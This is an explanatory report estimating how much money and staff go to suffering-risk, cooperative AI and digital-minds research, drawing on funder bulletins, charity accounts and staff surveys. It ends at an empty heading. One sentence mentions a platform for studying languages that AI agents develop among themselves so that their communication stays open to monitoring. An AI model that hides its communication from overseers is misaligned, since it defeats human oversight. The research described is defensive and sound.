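# How much money and how many researchers go to suffering-risk, cooperative AI and digital-minds research

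## What the three agendas are and what an estimate measures

Suffering-risk research, cooperative AI and digital-minds research are three small fields close to AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Suffering-risk researchers study how to avoid futures with enormous amounts of suffering. Cooperative AI researchers study how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and digital-minds researchers study whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. People in these fields often describe them as neglected, meaning that few people and little money go into them. Most of the figures behind that description are rough guesses. Some are headcounts, some are amounts that a funder has promised, and some are amounts that an organization has spent.

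### The three agendas

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an outcome containing far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. This definition follows *S-risks*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which problems to work on. Many people reserve the term for outcomes worse than human extinction. The harm could be deliberate, a side effect (as with factory farming), or natural. A typical project looks for ways to make AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists among the more robust approaches. The worry is that powerful rivals, or AI systems acting for them, could get into conflicts that leave every side worse off, and that some of those conflicts would involve deliberate cruelty.

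Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and avoid conflict and collusion. It starts from the premise that systems that seem safe individually can still produce bad outcomes when they interact. Much of the work is academic. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org ran a joint call for projects on multi-agent safety, with awards of up to $1 million over one or two years, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the charitable funding platform Manifund. One project of this kind is GlossoGen, an open-source platform that Schmidt Sciences launched in September 2026 for studying the languages that AI agents develop among themselves, with the aim of keeping their communication open to monitoring.

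Digital-minds research, which includes work on AI welfare, studies whether AI systems could have experiences or moral status, and how people should then treat them. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, describes activity ranging from theories of consciousness and tests of what AI models prefer to company policies such as letting a model leave a conversation. A typical project is the nonprofit Eleos AI's welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Regranting in 2026* describes it as the first officially commissioned evaluation of this kind.

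### Why people want the numbers

Interest in these figures comes largely from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Head counts can strongly influence that judgment. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* makes the case for working on AI risk partly by noting that only around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks.

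The reasoning has a formal version, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into an equation:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

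The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness depends only on the field's present budget. An extra $1 million is a 20% increase for a field that spends $5 million a year and a 0.2% increase for one that spends $500 million. If importance and tractability are equal, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

The usual reason to expect equal tractability is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. The hundredfold ratio holds only if progress grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of the budget solves about the same share of the problem, whether from $5 million to $10 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks that theory and evidence favor this pattern, but allows that returns might increase at very small scales,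 which is where all three agendas are. A tenth researcher may well get more done with nine colleagues to build on than the first did alone. Large fields can break the pattern too. Donny Feng gives the example of solar energy, where returns follow an S-shaped curve. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity and has plenty of room to grow.

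The main objection is that a field may be small because progress in it is hard. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that a problem may be neglected because it is irrelevant or intractable, and that it is hard to know which without looking into the problem. For example, few institutes work directly on the causes of aging, partly because many scientists think such research is very difficult.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores the objection with a simple model. It assumes that a cause with *r* dollars has an impact of (*p* + *u*) × ln *r*, where *p* is the importance and tractability that a donor can see and *u* is the part the donor cannot see. One more dollar then does (*p* + *u*)/*r* of good. The donor knows *p* and *r* but has to guess *u*. If other funders chose their causes without knowing anything about *u*, the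 best guess is zero, and a small budget is as good a sign of marginal impact as the framework assumes. But if other funders know something about *u*, they will have put more money where *u* is high. A small budget is then a hint that *u* is low, which removes some of the cause's apparent advantage. In the extreme case, all the other funders share the donor's values, have full information and act on it. They move money until the last dollar does equal good in every cause they fund, so the size of a budget no longer indicates which of those causes would benefit more from another dollar.

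A lot depends on why other funders have stayed away. If they simply care less about the beneficiaries than the donor does, the donor can largely ignore the objection, and the essay recommends looking for such differences in values. *Neglectedness is not enough* lists people in the distant future, nonhuman beings and low-probability risks among the things that people consistently overlook. S-risk and digital-minds research fit that description closely.

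Other informed people hold back for different reasons. Birnbaum went to a conference on AI consciousness thinking that digital minds might be a top priority, and left thinking that the available interventions were weaker than expected. Birnbaum argues that without reliable indicators of consciousness, it is hard to tell which interventions would help. 80,000 Hours knows the s-risk field and still puts more effort into preventing extinction, partly because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. In the model, *u* stands for judgments like these. Low spending on the three agendas is some evidence that an extra dollar would achieve a lot, but a hundredfold difference in budgets does not imply a hundredfold difference in impact.

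### Whose work counts

A narrow definition of an agenda counts only work that people do explicitly for its sake, while a wide definition adds work on the same questions that people do for other reasons. The difference can be very large. Biomedical researchers in general, for example, have probably done more to slow aging than the few institutes devoted to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, concedes that something similar may be true of its own field. Reducing political polarization might lower s-risks, and many people who work on polarization have never thought about s-risks. To that extent, the problem is less neglected than a narrow count suggests.

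80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort and accounts for the rest when it assesses tractability, because new money achieves less in a field where others have already tried the promising ideas. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. Comparing a narrow count of digital-minds research with a broad count of AI safety creates the same problem.

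On the 80,000 Hours scale, two points stand for a factor of ten, and a gap of three points or less between two problems' total scores is a close call. Getting a budget wrong by a factor of two moves the score by only 0.6 points, so a rough guess can be good enough for comparing problems. Switching from a narrow to a wide definition could move the score much more.

### Five numbers for one organization

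Even with the definition settled, a single organization can yield several different figures. Take an invented research group, the Harbor Institute, in 2026:

| Measure | What it counts | Harbor Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Money a funder has promised, often for several years | $6 million over three years |
| Grant | Money a funder has awarded, under the date of the award | $2.5 million |
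| Annual spending | Money the organization used during the year | $1.8 million |
| Headcount | Everyone who works there, at whatever hours | 14 people |
| Full-time equivalents (FTEs) | Full working years | 9 |

The grant, which is the first installment of the commitment, exceeds the institute's 2026 spending because it arrived that year but also has to pay for part of 2027. Someone could accurately report either that the institute secured $6 million in 2026 or that it spent $1.8 million. The staff page lists six people working full time, four working half time and four advisers working quarter time, which makes nine full-time equivalents (6 + 2 + 1).

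Real announcements have the same ambiguity. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, which could mean about €7 million to €17 million a year. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact, a training organization, a three-year grant of $25.6 million. A tally by award date puts all of it in 2025, although it averages about $8.5 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to a press report that Manifund cites.

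*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the commitments that the research nonprofit FAR.AI had obtained during 2025. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of staff at AI safety organizations, lists 15 FTEs at FAR.AI. Mistaking the commitments for one year's spending would give an even odder result, a cost of $2 million per researcher.

Counts of people can also overstate how much work a subject gets. About 150 people attended the Eleos AI conference on AI consciousness and welfare, but Birnbaum thinks the field has far fewer full-time equivalents (FTEs). An organization's FTEs may also include work on other subjects. McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, and a staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with governing the most powerful kinds of AI. McAleese agreed that 25 might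 be too high.

### Turning people into money

Since staff numbers are often easier to find than accounts, estimators convert one into the other:

annual cost = FTEs × average gross salary × overhead factor

The overhead factor covers everything an employer pays beyond gross salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30%, and offices, travel, events and computing power add more. With nine FTEs, an average salary of $100,000 and a factor of 2, the Harbor Institute costs $1.8 million a year.

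The factor of about 2 is McAleese's rule of thumb, based on the tax returns of only two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a center of theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. The data are also old. McAleese last updated the calculation in January 2025, and MIRI had by then turned from technical research to advocacy. Using these two ratios instead of 2 puts the Harbor Institute's cost between $1.4 million and $3 million. Philosophers who work on digital minds probably belong near the lower ratio because they need little computing power, while a group that runs experiments with many AI agents could be closer to the upper one.

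The 80,000 Hours scoring table uses a lower cost per person. It equates $1 million of annual spending with ten full-time staff, or $100,000 per person with all costs included. With an overhead factor of 2, the salary would be $50,000.

No published estimate seems to cover all three agendas together. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, and Birnbaum makes a similar guess for digital minds, but neither provides a calculation. McAleese's tables include the Center on Long-Term Risk and a university group working on multi-agent alignment, but leave out Eleos AI and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Manifund sorts its totals by funder, not by subject. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic has supported organizations in all three fields, and its total giving is the closest thing to a joint figure. It gave around $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic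 Ventures*, but that total isn't broken down and includes grants to other causes, such as preventing the misuse of AI.

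## Total funding and staff of AI safety

Grantmakers gave roughly $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025. The funding figures are sums of the amounts Manifund lists for 13 large funders, and they exclude governments and the AI companies' own research. The staff figure comes from McAleese's tables of organizations and excludes many academics.

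### Funding up to 2024

McAleese also made the main earlier survey of funding, which covers 2014 to 2024. It is a funder-side count, which adds up the grants that funders report. McAleese searched the grant databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other funds for research on risks from advanced AI, and excluded work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs. About half the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gave small grants to individuals and new projects, came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese subtracted those transfers to avoid counting the money twice.

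AI safety funding in 2023 was small by today's standards. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year at about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million. Together, the three funds gave roughly $80 million. McAleese also cites an older estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017.

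Multi-year grants make the yearly figures fluctuate. Open Philanthropy, for example, awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley $11 million over five years. The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, and some grantees may never have received their money.

McAleese left out the largest gift, $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, received in 2021. One reader calculated that the field's funding would rise by half if the institute gave away a tenth of the money each year. Its grants have been much smaller. Manifund reports eight from 2025, totaling $7.08 million.

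McAleese had to guess at the money outside the big funds, and put it at about $32 million a year for safety teams inside AI companies, at least $1 million from individual donors, and about $1 million from universities and the public bodies that fund them. The academic figure could be far too low, since McAleese's range ran from $220,000, counting only academics connected with effective altruism, to $64 million, counting other relevant academic work too. The upper end is more than Open Philanthropy spent in 2023. McAleese chose a figure near the bottom because funders such as Open Philanthropy already seemed to be paying for most of the academic safety groups.

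### The 2026 funder bulletin

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, 2026, is the most detailed recent survey of AI safety funding. For each funder, Manifund uses public information such as grant lists, announcements and job advertisements, and fills the gaps with estimates and private communications. If a funder also supports other causes, Manifund tries to count only its spending on AI safety.

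Some of the funders are little known outside the field. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to fund. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, mainly for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, uses part-time evaluators to advise several donors at once. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pays for urgent projects, and the GTR AI Safety Fund distributes the €50 million that Jan Beckers committed. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

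| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Planned giving for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess, from $130M+ in grants it was finalizing in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its planned giving |
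| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for the first round |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Guess; most awards not yet announced |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants up to November 1, scaled to a full year |
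| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Commitment spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants up to November 1, scaled to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when its predecessor closed |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Coefficient Giving makes up 72% of the 2025 total, so an error in its row matters more than an error in any other. Manifund got its figure of $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, a category wider than AI. Two weeks before October 1, 2026, the second list totaled $97.0 million. It then shrank by $12 million, more than Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in all of 2025, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. Coefficient's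 own published figure is $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that figure instead would make the total for all funders $508 million, though Coefficient's description of it doesn't mention policy work.

Comparing the Coefficient row with McAleese's $46 million for 2023 suggests that the largest funder's giving grew ninefold in two years. Some of that growth is probably real, and some comes from counting wider categories. Longview says it more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025. SFF's yearly totals, which all come from the same source, changed little, from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. They rose to $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, joined Tallinn as a second donor.

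### Money counted twice

Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows of the table but thinks this makes little difference to the total. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, which moved about $5.9 million that year. The Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and BlueDot Impact gets part of its funding from Coefficient. Even if every dollar from four small funders (BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund) also appeared in another row, removing their rows would reduce the 2026 total by $68 million, which is less than 4%.

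Double-counting Longview's funding could have a bigger effect on the total. McAleese left Longview out of the earlier survey partly because a lot of its funding seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. If all the money it moved in 2025 came from there, the total for that year would be about $60 million, or 11%, too high. Longview now advises many donors, so the real overlap is probably smaller, but it doesn't publish a breakdown by donor.

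### Records and forecasts

In the 2025 column, $461 million, or about four-fifths of the total, comes from published grant lists and announcements by Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The rest consists of round numbers for Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF.

A published grant may not have been paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Only $6.15 million of the recommended money had reached recipients when the announcement was published. Manifund's row counts the whole round as AI safety, although some of the recipients don't work on AI. The recommendations included about $2.25 million for the biosecurity projects SecureBio and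 SecureDNA, and $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

Most of the 2026 column is planned funding. Only the figures for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund are based mainly on grants already recommended or made, and they add up to about $80 million, or 4% of the total. By November 1, Coefficient's public lists included $287 million for 2026, compared with a planned $1 billion, but several of its largest grants are missing from the lists. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published its grants for "AI resilience", a program that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Much of the foundation's $250 million may therefore go to work that other funders would not call AI safety.

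Longview's row shows how fragile these forecasts are. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That summer, Manifund doubled the increase to get a full-year estimate of about $350 million. The November version instead uses Longview's old target of $200 million, which lowered the forecast by $150 million. The column's total hardly changed, because Manifund had also added Astralis and raised its figures for SFF and Lightcone Commons.

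Giving is clearly rising, since several large funders independently report plans to give two or three times as much as in 2025. Manifund observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Public attention to AI in the past few years had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

### Money outside the bulletin

Government money is the largest gap in the table. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute now runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding the whole fund to the table would count some grants twice. Manifund found no breakdown of how much each backer contributed. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA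 and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Nobody seems to have published an annual total that combines public money with private grants.

Companies also support outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that would be $50 million a year, more than SFF gave in 2025, but computing power can't pay researchers' salaries.

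Other published totals cover many years and are easy to mistake for annual spending. Manifund's Trace database listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when it launched in August 2026. By November 1 it listed $3.5 billion, across more than 4,900 grants and over 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. The total rose by $700 million in under three months, probably because Manifund was still adding old grants along with new ones. Trace also includes estimates, such as $47 million for AISTOF's giving since 2023, of which it itemizes only 9%.

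A smaller cumulative figure has circulated in American politics. According to Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she calls the AI doom movement, found that Moskovitz, Tallinn and two cryptocurrency billionaires had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her total covers many years of giving, while Coefficient alone plans to give $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026.

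AI safety funding could soon grow well beyond these totals. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers giving to all causes, but if a twentieth of it went to AI safety, the resulting $2 billion a year would exceed everything in the 2026 column.

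### Counting the staff

For a September 2025 analysis of the field's growth, McAleese searched for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety. The technical table lists 70 organizations with 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 68 organizations with 620 FTEs after subtracting those that had closed. A second table, for governance, policy and advocacy, lists 45 organizations with 489 FTEs.

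Governments appear much more prominently in the staff data than in the funding data. The UK AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs across the two tables, the European AI Office has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10, which together is about 12% of the listed staff. At least one entry appears to be a mistake, since the technical table lists Apart Research, a nonprofit that organizes research sprints, twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40.

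McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, so by these figures the field nearly tripled in three years. The curve McAleese fitted to the new data shows slower growth, about 21% a year for technical staff. This may be because the table gives only one staff figure for each organization, along with its founding year. If the curve uses that figure for every year, it counts 40 safety researchers at Anthropic from its founding in 2021 and overstates the field's past size. The 2022 list may also have missed more organizations than the new one, which would exaggerate the growth between the two estimates.

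### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

The main objection came from a researcher at CHAI, who argued that McAleese had counted only people who work at AI safety organizations. Many others do AI safety research at universities and elsewhere without calling it that, some of them nearly full-time. The researcher also pointed out that the list lacked many Chinese groups and several American centers for "responsible AI", and that it gave CHAI 10 FTEs when the researcher would have estimated 18.

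McAleese agreed that the count was a proxy for the size of the field. A researcher who spends half the week on new alignment methods and the other half on ordinary benchmarks would not appear in it. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people but did not estimate how many there were.

Broad institutes have the opposite effect, inflating the count. The staff member who thought that only a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's work was relevant expected the same problem at other such groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which McAleese lists with 15 FTEs. McAleese replied that the figures already included a guess at the relevant share of each organization's work. Cutting both institutes to a quarter would remove 30 FTEs, or 6% of the non-technical total. The CHAI researcher expected the missing people to outnumber the surplus ones, which seems right, because correcting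 a handful of institutes removes a few dozen FTEs, while the unlabeled academics could number in the hundreds. On Google Scholar, more than 300 researchers described their field as AI governance in 2025, up from 45 in 2022, though that label doesn't show how much of their time they spend on it.

80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI safety, counting only the technical subjects of alignment and control. This estimate is more comparable to McAleese's count of 620 technical FTEs than to McAleese's total of 1,100, nearly half of which is governance and advocacy staff. The difference of almost 400 could come from part-time researchers, people outside the listed organizations, or rounding to a convenient number.

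Birnbaum puts the number of AI safety researchers higher still, at a few thousand. That is plausible under a wide definition that includes academics and company staff who work on related problems. The definition greatly affects any comparison with a small field, since 50 people are 5% of 1,000 but less than 2% of 3,000.

The funding data fit Birnbaum's figure better than McAleese's. With McAleese's overhead factor of 2, a $100,000 salary costs $200,000, so the $566 million from 2025 would pay for about 2,800 people for a year. McAleese's tables list fewer than half as many, and some of those work for governments and companies that need no grants. This is weak evidence, though, because grants awarded in 2025 also pay for later years, and many safety researchers earn much more than $100,000.

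### The three agendas in the staff tables

Three entries in McAleese's tables clearly belong to the s-risk or cooperative AI agendas. The Center on Long-Term Risk has 5 FTEs, the research group of the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has 8, and the startup Softmax has 3. McAleese classifies the last two under multi-agent alignment, which is close to cooperative AI. That gives

(5 + 8 + 3) ÷ (645 + 489) = 16 ÷ 1,134 ≈ 1.4%

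S-risk research accounts for 0.4% of FTEs and cooperative AI for 1.0%. Digital-minds research is counted as zero because the tables contain no organization that specializes in it. The total includes 25 FTEs at organizations that had closed, but leaving them out doesn't change the rounded percentages.

The tables omit several specialist groups, including Eleos AI; the Cooperative AI Foundation; the Center for Reducing Suffering, which works on s-risks; and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which studies the moral status of animals and AI systems. They also don't separately list researchers at broader organizations who spend part of their time on one of the agendas.

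The share is so small that missing a few people changes it a lot. Adding an illustrative 30 FTEs for the missing specialists would raise it from 1.4% to 4.0% (46 ÷ 1,164). Replacing McAleese's total with 3,000 researchers would then lower it to 1.5%. But the 1.5% compares a narrow count of people working on these agendas with a broad count of AI safety researchers. Many of the extra researchers would be academics, and some may well work on cooperation between AI systems or on machine consciousness.

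## Estimates for suffering-risk research

The most commonly repeated estimate is that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing suffering risks (s-risks). It comes from Benjamin Hilton's September 2022 profile of s-risks for 80,000 Hours. Two small charities, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), specialize in the subject. Together they had 14 staff in 2026 and budgets of roughly $2.1 million in 2025.

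### Fewer than 50 people

"Fewer than 50" is an upper bound, so the actual number could be 15 or 49. It is also a headcount, regardless of hours worked, so the number of full-time equivalents must be lower. Nobody has published an estimate of how much lower.

The number is also four years old. It was still on the 80,000 Hours page in October 2025, and in November 2026 the 80,000 Hours archive still dated the profile September 2022. By McAleese's figures, AI safety as a whole nearly tripled its staff between 2022 and 2025, so a 2022 number could easily be too low. But the two charities' staff lists give little evidence of that, since CLR has shrunk and CRS has grown by only a few people.

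The estimate implies spending of less than $5 million a year if each person costs $100,000, the rate 80,000 Hours uses. If each person costs $200,000, based on a $100,000 salary and McAleese's overhead factor, the limit is $10 million. Part-time work would lower both limits.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR, a London charity, mostly researches how to keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflict. Its published, audited accounts make it the best-documented organization in the field. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Center on Long-Term Risk*, a page on the charity register for England and Wales, CLR's spending rose from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. Its income fell over the same period, from £3.38 million to £2.31 million.

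An organization's income can be a poor measure of how much work it did that year. In a fundraising post, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, 2023) said that a funding shortfall had forced it to cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and that staff had taken voluntary pay cuts. Donors then gave so much that CLR ended the year with a surplus of about £1 million. An estimate of its 2023 spending based on its income would have been 50% too high.

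The 2024 total needs a different correction, for office costs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) reports spending of £2,355,759 and an average staff of 17, with part-timers counted pro rata, which is about £139,000 per person. But CLR gave up its office that year. It spent £602,134 on rent and maintenance, set aside another £115,000 for repairs to the premises it was leaving, and wrote off its improvements to the building. The office cost nearly £1 million in total, more than the £856,649 CLR spent on staff.

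The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected to spend £2.26 million that year, excluding grants to others, according to the main version of its *Budget* (2024). It actually spent £2.22 million on that basis, 2% less. But it spent a third less on employees than planned, and its rent and maintenance cost nearly double the amount budgeted for the office.

CLR's average staff count rose from 13 in 2023 to 17 in 2024, even though its salary bill fell by 10%. Part of the explanation is that five employees received £60,000 or more in 2024, down from nine. CLR also had some staff on temporary contracts, which ended late in the year.

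The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget* (2025) totals £1,496,017, or about $2.0 million, which is 23% less than the 2024 figure of £1.94 million for the same items. Both totals exclude depreciation and grants to outside researchers. Including them in the 2024 figure alone would make the cut 36%. The budget reduces rent to £138,240 and allots £153,031 to computing power and paid online workers.

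These documents also let us test McAleese's rule that an organization costs about twice its wages. The rule fits CLR's budget for 2025, an ordinary year, in which total spending is 2.1 times salaries. It fits badly for 2024, when CLR moved out of an expensive office and the ratio was 3.1, close to Redwood Research's.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists no 2026 budget on its *Transparency* page, which it updated in October 2026. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives the only published amount for that year, the $400,000 that CLR hoped to raise to hire up to five people, pay for computing power and keep a year's expenses in reserve. The $400,000 is the gap between what CLR had and what it wanted, so it does not measure the cost of running the organization.

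### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is much smaller and relies entirely on individual donors. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, CRS (2025) put its usual yearly budget at around $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026, after growing from three people to seven. A co-founder explained in a reply to a reader that the budget could cover seven people because many worked part time, for a total of about 5 FTEs. The co-founder also did not need a regular salary, and the others earned moderate ones.

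The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives a different number, with $200,000 supporting the equivalent of three full-time team members. Both numbers could be right if unpaid or barely paid work makes up the other two. The cost per full-time person would be $40,000 with five people and about $67,000 with three.

The older accounts are rougher. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) *2024 Financial Report* (2024) lists £89,939 of spending between January and October, 99% of it on salaries and paid work tests for job applicants. At that rate, a full year would cost about £108,000 ($136,000), which fits the usual budget. However, subtracting the spending from the available funds leaves £82,516, and CRS carried forward only £57,646. If it also spent the missing £25,000, the full-year figure would be closer to $175,000.

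As of July 2026, the *Team* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) listed five staff, a communications consultant, a part-time contributor and two advisers. One of the five staff was also a doctoral student. A strict count of s-risk research would include only part of CRS's staff time, because it also works on suffering-focused ethics, meaning moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. One of its main projects for 2026 was a book about the personal challenges of trying to reduce suffering.

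### Adding up the two organizations

The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.26 for 2024, the rate in the dollar version of CLR's budget, and at $1.33 for 2025, the rate CRS used in its fundraiser.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR staff | 17 (average) | No staff list | 9 (November) |
| CRS staff | No figure | 7 people, about 5 FTEs | 5 (July) |
| **Both, staff** | | | **14** |
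| CLR money | $2.97M spent | $1.99M budgeted | No figure |
| CRS money | $0.14M, scaled up from ten months | $0.125M, its usual budget | $0.2M expected |
| **Both, money** | **$3.1M** | **$2.1M** | |

The $2.1 million for 2025 is about 0.4% of the $566 million that large funders gave to AI safety that year. S-risk research also made up about 0.4% of the FTEs in McAleese's tables, but this is partly a coincidence, because McAleese counted only some of the two charities' staff.

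Including CRS's consultant and part-time contributor and CLR's four research affiliates, who are not on staff, brings the total for 2026 to 20. At least one of the affiliates was studying for a master's degree. CLR also took on eight summer fellows, who add 1.3 FTEs if they stayed for two months, as the fellows did in 2024. Trustees and advisers are best left out, partly because some would be counted twice. Tobias Baumann, for example, works at CRS and sits on CLR's board.

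The field would need about 30 more people elsewhere to reach 50. There are certainly some, including independent researchers and people at broader organizations who spend part of their time on s-risks. CLR's grants support only a handful. In 2024 its fund made three grants totaling £128,874, and CLR recommended four more totaling £9,724. So 50 still looks like a safe upper bound for the number of people working explicitly on s-risks, and the real number could be well below it. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the difference between 20 people and 50 is only 0.8 points.

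CRS costs about $40,000 per FTE, and CLR cost about $175,000 per staff member in 2024, including its office. At those rates, thirty more people would add between $1.2 million and $5.3 million. Explicit s-risk research would then cost between $2 million a year, if hardly anyone works outside the two charities, and about $7 million. The upper end is probably too high because independent researchers have no office to pay for.

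### Conflicting counts of one organization

Published FTE counts for CLR alone differ by up to a factor of ten. McAleese gave 5 in September 2025, and the 2024 *Shallow Review*, a survey of technical AI safety research, gave 10–50.

In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff: six researchers, the managing director, a research community manager and an operations manager. McAleese's estimate of 5 is therefore about right for researchers but too low for the whole organization, and the low end of the *Shallow Review*'s range is just above the current total.

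Some of the disagreement comes from timing. A Center on Long-Term Risk staff page from about 2023 lists 12 staff, nine of them in research, and the accounts give an average of 17 staff for 2024. Both numbers fall in the lower part of the 10–50 range. Several people then left. The executive director stepped down in January 2025, and the research director, Mia Taylor, left that August, shortly before McAleese published the count.

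But departures can't fully explain a figure of five. CLR budgeted £721,104 for salaries in 2025, or £144,000 each for five people, yet none of its employees earned more than £80,000 in 2024. The budget would cover nine people at £80,000 each, and more at lower salaries. Unless CLR left much of the money unspent, McAleese must have counted mainly researchers. Nine is the better number for estimating the organization's costs. The top of the *Shallow Review* range was unrealistic because 50 people at CLR would have exceeded Hilton's limit for the whole world.

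The *Shallow Review* also lists $1,327,000 of publicly announced funding for CLR in 2023–4. CLR's accounts show income of £5.35 million (about $6.8 million) for those two calendar years, so the announced funding was only about a fifth of the total. In 2023, more than half of CLR's income came from related parties, meaning people or organizations with close ties to the charity. A search of grant databases can easily miss such money, so an estimate of s-risk funding based only on announced grants could be several times too low.

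### What counts as s-risk work

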